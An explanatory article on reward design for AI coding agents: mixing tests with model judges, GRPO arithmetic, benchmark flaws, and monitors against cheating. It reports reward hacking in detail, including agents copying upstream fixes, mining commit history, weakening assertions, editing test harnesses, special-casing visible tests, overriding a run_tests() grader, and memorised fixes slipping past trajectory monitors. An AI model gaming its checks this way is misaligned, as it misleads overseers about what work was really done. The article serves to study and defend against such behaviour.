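# Combining executable checks with model judgment in rewards for AI agents

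## Two kinds of check and the ways to join them in one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, giving the attempt a score called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An AI agent is a language model that works through tools such as a command line, a browser or a booking system. A program can compute the agent's reward by running tests on what it produced, or by comparing a database before and after the agent's work. A second language model can also read the result and grade it. Programs miss much of what people want from the work, and language models are easy to fool, so several recent training systems use both.

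An agent might be asked to fix a bug and write the customer a note about the change. Tests can show whether the bug is gone, but no program can determine whether the note is clear. Such a task is partly verifiable, meaning that a program can check only some of its requirements. Much software and office work is like this.

### How an agent learns from a score

The policy is the model being trained, which chooses the agent's actions. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls, edits and final output. An attempt made during training is also called a rollout. In the simplest arrangement, the training algorithm receives the trajectory and one number.

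The algorithm behind most of the work described here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy attempts the same prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Because the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with its group, a reward of 0.6 discourages an attempt if the group averages 0.8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)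 notes that, for this reason, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods.

If all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, so some variants of GRPO discard such groups. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. In a group of two, attempts that score 0.63 and 0.58 get advantages of +1 and −1, the same as attempts that score 1 and 0.

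### What tests and judges get wrong

An executable check is a program that returns a verdict without using a model. A model judge is a language model prompted to score an output or a trajectory, often against a rubric, a list of written criteria that the judge marks one by one. Some systems instead use a reward model, which is trained specifically to output a score. All three sometimes accept a bad attempt (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative).

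*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026), a report on training Alibaba's coding agents, uses three measures of a reward signal. A signal is scalable if computing it for every training attempt is practical. It is faithful if it reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrow proxy. It is robust if it stays accurate on unusual inputs and as the policy gets better at earning the reward. According to the report, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the user's intent. Model judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable. Review by human experts is faithful and robust but far too slow and expensive for training.

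The scheme is useful, but it somewhat overstates how reliable tests are. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers increased the number of tests in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. The original tests had been accepting many wrong programs. Tests can also reject correct programs. The Qwen team found software tests that required a misspelling in the output because the original programmer had made one, so a correct solution that spelled the word properly would fail.

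Model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In one comparison in Gupta and Joshi's survey, using the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Responses with only a single symbol or a stock opening, and no answer, pushed Llama-3-70B's average false positive rate to 80.6%, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

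### Four ways to combine them

Let T be the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let J be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes two attempts. Attempt A passes the tests, but the code is clumsy and the note is curt, so J = 0.4. Attempt B fails the tests but is very well written, so J = 0.9.

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B | If every attempt fails the tests |
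|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.3T + 0.7J | 0.58 | 0.63 | The judge alone ranks them |
| Weighted sum, 0.6T + 0.4J | 0.76 | 0.36 | The judge alone ranks them |
| Gate, T × J | 0.4 | 0 | All score 0 and nothing is learned |
| Scoring within passed and failed groups | near 1 | near 0 | The judge alone ranks them |
| Gate plus a later veto | 0.4, or 0 if the monitor objects | 0 | All score 0 and nothing is learned |

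B is a realistic case. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate customer-service-style agents, researchers deliberately degraded some agents and had people rate the conversations. One agent, which the researchers cut off after a fixed number of steps, never completed a task and scored 0.00 on the executable check. People gave it 4.64 on a satisfaction scale from 1 to 7, the highest of any degraded agent, because each turn on its own looked helpful.

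**Weighted sum.** With a weight of 0.3 on the tests and 0.7 on the judge, B beats A by 0.63 to 0.58, and GRPO would train the policy towards the attempt that left the bug in place. Any test weight above one third would put A ahead for this pair. For a pass to outrank a failure whatever scores the judge gives, the test weight w must exceed one half, because the worst possible pass scores w and the best possible failure scores 1 − w.

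The same formula extends to many criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the judge mark each rubric item as met or not. The reward is the weighted share of items met, with weights such as 1.0 for essential items and 0.3 for optional ones. A pass/fail reward is the special case with one item. They found fixed weights easy to control but brittle, and got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. That removes the hand-tuned weights, but then nothing guarantees that an essential item outweighs the rest.

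In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against plain sums. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, adding a rule-based checker's verdict to a reward model's score and giving the checker a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. On easily checked problems, the three versions scored 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9, against 62.0 for their proposed method. On problems that are hard to check, the sums reached at most 61.4, against 73.2. Changing the weight hardly helped. The proposed method also puts more emphasis on difficult prompts, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to how it combines the two scores.

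**Gate.** A gate sets the reward to zero, or to some fixed low value, when a condition fails, whatever the other scores are. Multiplying T by J gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of zero. A pass that the judge scores at zero ties with a failure, which a designer may or may not want. On hard tasks, if every attempt fails the tests, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompts where it has the most to learn.

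Designers soften this in various ways. *TEMPO* (2026), which trains models to make predictions that researchers then backtest on past data, multiplies its reward by a score for how much of the evidence list the reasoning cites, but never lets that factor drop below 0.2. A similar floor for the bug-fixing agent would leave A at 0.4 and give B 0.18. It would also let the agent learn from a group in which every attempt fails. But the judge's opinion would then count at full strength, because every attempt carries the same factor of 0.2, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Likewise, giving the judge a small weight in a weighted sum limits its influence only in groups where some attempts pass and others fail.

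A gate can depend on only some of the tests. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains tutoring agents that edit a learner's files and records, reserves its gate for critical violations such as corrupting protected data. A violation sets the reward to zero, and the judge is not called. Otherwise the reward is a weighted sum of a score for the effects of the agent's tool calls (0.35), a score for doing the steps in order (0.35), and the judge's score (0.30). A half-finished task therefore still earns some reward, but a good explanation can't make up for damaged records. Rewards for banking agents use mandatory requirements within a longer checklist in much the same way.

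**Scoring within the passed and failed groups.** The test result sets the range an attempt's reward falls in, and the learned score sets only its position within that range. Tao and colleagues compress the reward model's scores into a narrow range around 0 for failures and around 1 for passes. A passing attempt therefore always scores higher than a failing one, and failed attempts can still be ranked against each other. That ranking may not be reliable, since it depends on the learned score alone.

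**Behaviour monitors.** The rules so far use only the results. Suppose A passed because the agent found the original fix on the internet and pasted it in. The tests pass, and the judge may rate the code well. Getting a high reward without doing the intended task is reward hacking, and catching this form of it requires reading the trajectory. A behaviour monitor is a rule set or model that reads the trajectory and corrects the reward afterwards. It can set the reward to zero or, as the Qwen team do, subtract a penalty.

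*InferenceBench* (2026) uses a veto of this sort in a benchmark rather than a training reward. Agents try to make a language-model server run faster. A measured gate requires the server to keep at least 95% of its original accuracy on 500 questions, because an agent could otherwise gain speed by damaging the model. Then a judge agent inspects the run for cheating, such as swapping in a different model or returning prewritten text. When people audited 50 runs by hand, they found one violation that the judge had missed and no false alarms, which is a good record, but the agents had never trained against this judge.

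### When both checks must accept

A gate with a minimum score for the judge accepts an attempt only if both checks accept it. Suppose the tests accept 10% of bad attempts and the judge accepts 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge accepts 20% of the bad attempts that pass the tests, so the combined false positive rate is 2%.

Requiring both checks to pass increases false negatives, because either check can wrongly reject a good attempt. If the tests reject 5% of good attempts and the judge independently rejects 10%, then 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of good attempts pass both, and the combined false negative rate is 14.5%.

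When good attempts are rare, adding the judge can greatly reduce the share of rewarded attempts that are bad, even though it slightly lowers Youden's index. This index is the share of good attempts a check accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts, which is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 for the tests alone and 0.855 − 0.02 = 0.835 for the two checks together. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time on a hard task, then out of 1,000 attempts, the tests alone would reward about 48 good ones and 95 bad ones, so two thirds of the rewarded attempts would be bad. The two checks together would reward about 43 good and 19 bad attempts, reducing the bad share to 31%.

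Another option is to accept an answer if either check accepts it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) includes a version in which a small language model rechecks answers that a rule-based checker rejected. This makes sense for a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. With the error rates above, it would be a poor choice because it would raise false positives to 28% while cutting false negatives to 0.5%.

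All of this depends on errors being independent, which is doubtful even before training starts. A subtly wrong attempt is likely to get past every check. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language-model judges on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the paper's calculation, the panel provided about as much information as 2.18 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

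Those figures are for agreement between judges. A test runs the code and a judge reads it, so their mistakes should overlap less, which is a good reason to combine them. Designers can help keep those mistakes separate by hiding the results of the executable checks from the judge, as in *Learning What to Change*, so that it can't defer to them. But if the overlap were total, every bad attempt that passed the tests would also pass the judge, and the combined false positive rate would be 10%, five times the hoped-for figure.

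### What training does to the error rates

A check's false positive rate depends on the attempts it is applied to, so a rate of 10% measured on one set can change as training changes the attempts.

Start with errors that the policy can't influence, as if somebody flipped a biased coin after each verdict. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does in that case. Let p be the probability that the policy produces a bad attempt, and D the check's Youden index. The average advantage of good attempts exceeds that of bad ones by D/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and p then changes over time as

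dp/dt = −η (D/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The sign of D settles the direction. If it is positive, bad attempts die out and the policy ends up where a perfect check would have taken it, only later. If D is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is negative the policy gets steadily worse. The equation also explains the trouble with hard tasks: at p = 1, when the policy never produces a good attempt, the right-hand side is zero and learning can't begin.

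Gupta and Joshi report experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python, with artificial noise in its rewards. The predicted change of direction occurred at D = 0. False positives also did more harm than false negatives. With D held at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

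Real checks make the same mistake on the same kind of output, and a policy can learn to produce that kind of output. Of the 100 bad attempts discussed earlier, 2 get past both checks. GRPO pushes down the other 98 and reinforces those 2. If the 2 have something in common that the policy can repeat, such as a patch that covers only the tested cases together with a confident note, the next batch will contain more of them. Selection alone can cause this, whether or not the policy intends it. The two checks may have been independent on the first day's attempts, but training favours attempts on which both are wrong. By the end, multiplying their error rates of 10% and 20% no longer gives the share of bad attempts that pass both. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which updates favour hacked answers over correct ones that earn the same reward, as well as cases in which nothing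 available during training could distinguish the two.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how a checker's errors affect training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the exact answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Random errors only slowed learning. Consistently rejecting correct answers that had a particular feature also only slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that feature. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other found a pattern of repeated English words that confused the language detector.

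Consistent false positives did much more harm. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so rewards within a group no longer differed and learning stalled. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model began opening its answers with that word and still mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy levelled off early. When the trigger was "python", the model began writing code-like text followed by an invented result, and according to Gupta and Joshi accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. According to Egashira and colleagues, accuracy levels off when the rewarded habit tends to accompany right answers, but collapses when the habit is common and accompanies wrong ones.

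Their result on lopsided errors bears most directly on the 2%. They halved the tolerance of the checker that accepted close answers, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the truth. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward steadily pushed the model towards overestimating or underestimating. Adding a judge to a set of tests also reduces the range of accepted mistakes, but that doesn't guarantee better training if the policy can still find the ones that remain.

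A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flawed check. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems whose original, unaltered tests were too weak. The models' share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow, and performance on held-out tests stayed within a margin set in advance. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed the whole literature, argue that how often a check errs matters less than whether the policy can discover and reproduce the error. That seems right, though the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematics, and they found no training studies of checks on agents. The Qwen team's own work with coding agents comes closest to filling that gap.

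Measuring a check once, before training, is therefore not enough. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checks for robots, proposes scoring the attempts twice at every checkpoint, once with the check used in training and once with a panel of checks that the policy has never trained against. A policy that has improved should do well on both. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that evaluators built from different models or random seeds may still share the errors that optimisation leads the policy to exploit, in which case a hacked attempt would get past the panel too.

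## Bug-fixing agents: tests first, then an audit of how the agent passed them

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trains coding agents to fix bugs using a reward that starts with tests. The team also uses a model at two points, though not to grade the repair itself. Before training, a judge discards tasks whose tests look wrong. During training, a behaviour monitor lowers the reward for attempts that passed the tests by taking a shortcut.

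### Turning a pull request into a task

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a proposed change to a project is called a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and merge it if they approve. A pull request often addresses an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and often includes new tests along with the fix.

The team turns these records into tasks with a pipeline described in *SWE-Universe* (2026). The pipeline splits each merged change into a fix patch, which repairs the code, and a test patch, which contains the tests. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and packs it into a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs. A building agent then writes a script, evaluation.sh, that runs the tests and returns pass or fail, which is used as the reward.

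The pipeline runs every script on two versions of the code. The script must fail when only the test patch is applied, because the bug is still there, and pass when both patches are applied. If a script passed on the broken code, an agent could earn the reward by changing nothing. If it failed on the repaired code, perhaps because a package was missing, even the original programmer's fix would score zero, and the agent would probably learn nothing from the task. When a script gives the wrong result on either version, the building agent revises it and tries again.

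The building agent could also cheat by writing a script that only searches the source files for a line from the known fix. Such a script would fail before the repair and pass after it without running the program. *SWE-Universe* therefore includes a detector that rejects superficial scripts during building.

The two runs test the script on only the broken code and one repair. During training, the agent will write other repairs, and nothing so far shows that the script classifies those correctly.

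### Tests that don't match the task

The Qwen team found many kinds of flaws in the tasks. One task's whole instruction was "do-while loop", but its tests also required a bitwise AND operator. Another instruction referred the reader to a private Slack channel. A task from the physics package PlasmaPy was to fix an import failure caused by a missing optional library, but its tests checked unrelated plasma calculations.

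The team finds such tasks with a judge that is itself an agent and can read files and run commands inside the task's container. The judge checks whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt. It also checks whether the tests are stricter than the instruction, which leads to false negatives, or more lenient, which leads to false positives. The team runs the judge several times on each task and uses the majority verdict.

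The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the judge finds). Versions of the judge scored between 90.78 and 94.67 on whether the instruction was clear. They scored lower on matching tests to instructions, between 75.00 and 81.19. The best score came from showing the judge some worked examples and the original fix.

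A judge with an F1 of 81.19 still accepts many bad tasks. Its precision was 75.93% and its recall 87.23%. If a positive verdict means "well matched", as the name of the measure suggests, these percentages are consistent with the judge accepting 54 tasks, 41 of which people also approved, and rejecting 6 that people had approved. About one in four accepted tasks would then have had unsuitable tests. The percentages for the version without the original fix are consistent with 37 correct acceptances, so the improvement comes from only a few tasks.

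Filtering nevertheless seems to have helped. The team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter and tested both versions on three public sets of GitHub tasks. The filtered version did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports these results as training curves and gives no single figure for the gain.

It also found that bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. A designer who took a zero solve rate as a sign of difficulty and gave those tasks extra attempts would use much of the training budget on tasks that nobody could pass fairly.

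This judge scores tasks before training begins, so the policy can't learn to exploit it, but the policy can still learn to exploit any lenient tests that the judge fails to filter out.

Many flawed tasks also get through human screening. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 of those 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were not in the instructions. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that were not part of the task.

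In one problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue asks for diagrams that show Python's type hints and doesn't mention that name, so many valid solutions crash before any test runs. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed, but the instruction describes only one of them.

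OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to 82 flawed problems, which is more than 16% of the 500 even if all the others are sound. Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its current benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

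OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After investigator agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, counted 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable.

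The agents and the engineers differed most over low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete repairs. This fault was the engineers' most common choice in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' most common choice in 4.1%. The Qwen team's judge is also an agent that reads tests and looks for gaps, so it may miss the same ones. Missing them matters because false positives, such as incomplete repairs that pass, tend to do the most harm in training.

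Overly strict tests can also teach an agent to look up answers, even if it rarely does so at the start. An agent that reads pylint's issue has little reason to call its function `get_annotation`, the name the test requires. It can pass by guessing luckily, remembering the project's code or looking up the original fix. If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes by finding the fix online, GRPO reinforces the eighth.

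### Monitoring the route to a pass

Tests can't detect whether an agent copied the original fix. To prevent copying, the Qwen team first removed all commits made after the original pull request from each repository's history and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

That was not enough. An automated review of Qwen-Turbo's attempts on the training data looked for seven suspicious behaviours. In *The Verification Horizon*, the team reports how often each occurred and how often those attempts passed the tests:

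| Behaviour | Typical evidence | Share of attempts | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving the solution | Downloading the original pull request's changes | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix | Searching GitHub for the exact title of the issue | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Mining the repository's history | Searching old commits for the number of the pull request | 21.11% | 56.55% |
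| Reasoning about the grader | Keeping a change because of how the grader probably works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the visible tests | Writing code that branches on a sample input | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing what the tests expect | Weakening an assertion or skipping a test | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test harness | Editing the settings that select which tests run | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Only the two behaviours that brought in outside information were associated with above-average success. The team infers that closing the leaks had removed most of the benefit of the other behaviours. That may be so, but an agent may also start editing test settings because it is already stuck, in which case the low success rate partly reflects hard tasks. The associations are weak in any case. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with success was +0.054 for retrieving the solution and −0.113 for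 changing the harness. Attempts that retrieved the solution made up only about 5% of all successes.

Other developers have found copying on a much larger scale. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used an agent to audit the trajectories of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The audit found that the model had retrieved the fix rather than derived it in 63% of the successful runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding solutions copied from projects' commit histories.

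Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports a similar problem in the company's own reinforcement learning, where its model found reference solutions in the repository history stored with the tasks. Pruning the history removed only the shallowest of several layers of hacks, and Poolside concluded that patching the benchmarks could never remove the deepest ones. Agents need terminals and web search for legitimate work, but they can also use them to find answers.

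The Qwen team responded by monitoring the whole trajectory. For each attempt, the system logs the commands, network accesses, git operations, files opened and edited, and the final patch, then compares this log with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak, and what to do about it. For example, the evidence might be a request to a GitHub page that contains the merged fix, the leaked information would be the fix itself, and the response would be a penalty.

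The penalty applies to individual tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes. Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A token-level penalty can instead reduce the credit for specific parts of the trajectory, such as the search that found the fix. The team does not give the size of the penalty, which matters because a small penalty may still leave cheating better rewarded than failing. If a pass earns 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.3, for example, a copied fix still earns more than an honest failure.

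A fixed list of patterns would soon go out of date, since the policy can learn shortcuts that nobody anticipated. After each training interval, the team samples new attempts, giving priority to those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An agentic reviewer, a model that can investigate the logs in several steps, looks for new shortcuts in these attempts. When a shortcut recurs, the team adds a pattern for it to the monitor before the next round. Attempts that passed the tests without triggering the monitor are the most useful to review, because an undetected shortcut would be among them.

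The team then compared Qwen-Turbo trained with the monitor to a baseline trained without it. A "clean" success passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a "hacked" success passes the tests and triggers it. Adding the two gives the ordinary pass rate. All figures are percentages of attempts, without the monitor and then with it:

| Benchmark | Clean successes | Hacked successes | All test passes |
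|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

With the monitor, the model passed the tests less often but had far more clean successes. Anyone looking only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored version. The training curves show that, without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising while the clean rate fell sharply late in training.

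### What "clean" leaves out

The same monitor defined a clean success and supplied the penalty during training. A policy can reduce that penalty by giving up shortcuts or by finding ones that the monitor's patterns don't cover, and the table would count both as clean successes. The fall in hacked successes from 28.57% to 0.56% therefore shows that the policy learned to avoid the monitor's patterns, but not how much undetected copying remained.

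An independent audit could distinguish between the two possibilities, but *The Verification Horizon* doesn't report one. Its appendices define the seven behaviours and give an example of each, but they don't include error rates for the monitor. The team did check the task-quality judge against human labels. A similar check of the monitor on, say, 200 clean successes would help readers judge its accuracy.

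The ordinary pass rate fell by 7.7 points on average and by 12.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where the baseline had the most hacked successes. This is some indirect evidence that the policy gave up many of its lookups, since the pass rate should have held steady if it had replaced every detected lookup with an equally effective undetected one. The policy could still be doing a smaller amount of hidden copying.

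The figures also allow a rough test of whether the model got better at fixing bugs unaided. Without the monitor in training, 37.76% of attempts triggered an alarm when the team checked them afterwards. All the clean successes were among the other 62.24%, so about 64.6% of the attempts without alarms passed. With the monitor, 61.3% did. The 20-point rise in clean successes therefore came from more attempts without alarms, not from a better success rate among them, and it doesn't amount to a 20-point gain in debugging skill. The comparison doesn't show that the two models were equally skilled, though, because the baseline may have looked up fixes mainly on hard tasks, leaving easier ones in the group without alarms.

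Some shortcuts may fall outside the monitor's scope. The patterns the team lists all concern access to information, such as searching for the original pull request or opening its changes. The list does not mention edits to the tests. It also does not mention code written to fit particular test inputs, which the team's review found in 30% of attempts. If the monitor has no patterns for these, an attempt that passes by special-casing counts as clean. Experiments in which researchers know which attempts cheated are a better way to measure that kind of failure.

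Memorization is even harder to monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems its reviewers had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instruction did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. In a separate test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instruction for some problems. An agent that remembers a fix doesn't need to search for it, so a log of its commands and network requests would contain nothing suspicious.

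The monitor could also flag honest work. In one of the Qwen team's examples of changing what the tests expect, an agent noted that it should not modify the tests and created a separate file to reproduce the bug. Programmers do this routinely, although the file could affect the grading if the agent left it behind. In another example, an agent planned to skip a test on versions of a library that lacked the feature, and the team notes that such changes can be legitimate. False alarms like these would make the baseline look worse than it was, and if they carried a penalty, training would discourage sensible debugging.

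Blocking access to outside answers gives evidence that doesn't depend on a monitor's patterns. When Jain sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, Opus's scores dropped sharply. Running the two Qwen models under the same restrictions would show how much each relied on outside help. The team did disable network access in a different experiment, on building whole repositories. Replaying the finished patch in a fresh sandbox can rule out tampering with the test environment, but a copied fix would still work there. None of these measures stops a model from using answers it has memorised.

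### Patches that pass but would not be merged

An agent can pass the tests without taking shortcuts and still write a patch that the project wouldn't accept. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them who or what had written it.

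METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

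Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed but failed at the main task. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

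METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as good if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests, so maintainers' fussiness over the last few details can't explain the whole gap.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's finding that most of the problems it audited had flawed tests can both be true. OpenAI selected problems that its model persistently failed and asked whether the tests would reject some correct solution. METR asked whether particular failed patches were correct, and a patch can be wrong even when its tests are unfair. METR's sample is also small.

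An audit of failures, such as OpenAI's first one, reveals little about lenient tests, because those tend to show up among the successes. The maintainers reviewed successes and found lenient tests in a benchmark that experts had already screened. The repairs were also small. The original human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier, smaller review in which METR staff judged the code themselves.

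METR draws cautious conclusions from these results. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompting might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger models have since been released. Test scores appeared to rise faster than maintainers' acceptance in METR's data, but that trend largely disappears when only the leading models are included.

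For training, the result means that two patches can earn the same reward even though a maintainer would merge one and send the other back. The Qwen team acknowledges that a repair of the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptom both pass the tests, so they get the same binary reward. The team's monitor doesn't help, because both patches may come from honest work. A judge that graded the code could distinguish them, but it would need examples of good and bad patches. Merged patches may not be reliable examples of good ones, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

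## Experiments with models that rewrite or special-case their tests

The Qwen team could count only the cheating that its monitor caught. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a loophole themselves, so that they know exactly what using it looks like. In one such experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its answer, but not that defining a function with the same name in the answer would replace the real one.

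The researchers kept a full set of correct tests that the model could not access. They counted an answer as a hack if it failed those tests but passed a `run_tests()` that the model had written itself. Before training, the model did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole and no countermeasure, it was hacking regularly within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of evaluation attempts, even though the researchers varied the function's name to rule out memorisation. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never hacked.

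GRPO can make such a rare accident common. Each step covered 256 attempts, so a behaviour with a frequency of 0.09% would turn up about once every four or five steps. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. If 15 failed without tampering with the tests and one passed by replacing them, the passing attempt got an advantage of about +3.9, the same as a lone correct answer would have got.

Some of the replacement tests checked nothing or printed results without comparing them to anything. Others checked a few cases whose answers the model had hard-coded, or expected the same wrong answers that its solution gave.

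### Penalties, screening and permission

The researchers tried several ways to prevent this. A penalty subtracts the value of a correct answer from the reward of any attempt that a monitor flags. Screening drops flagged attempts from the update, so the model learns nothing from them. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that requests or permits the hack during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. The researchers hoped the model would associate hacking with the instruction and stop when the instruction was removed.

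Penalties and screening both need a monitor. The most accurate monitor used ground-truth labels from the hidden tests. The researchers also made two less accurate versions, correct 90% and 70% of the time, by randomly flipping some of those labels. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 to act as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

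With the ground-truth monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both resulting models also solved more problems than the model trained without any loophole, which the researchers did not expect and could not fully explain. Screening allowed some hacking because it removed only answers that failed the hidden tests. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the update, so the model learned to replace them more often.

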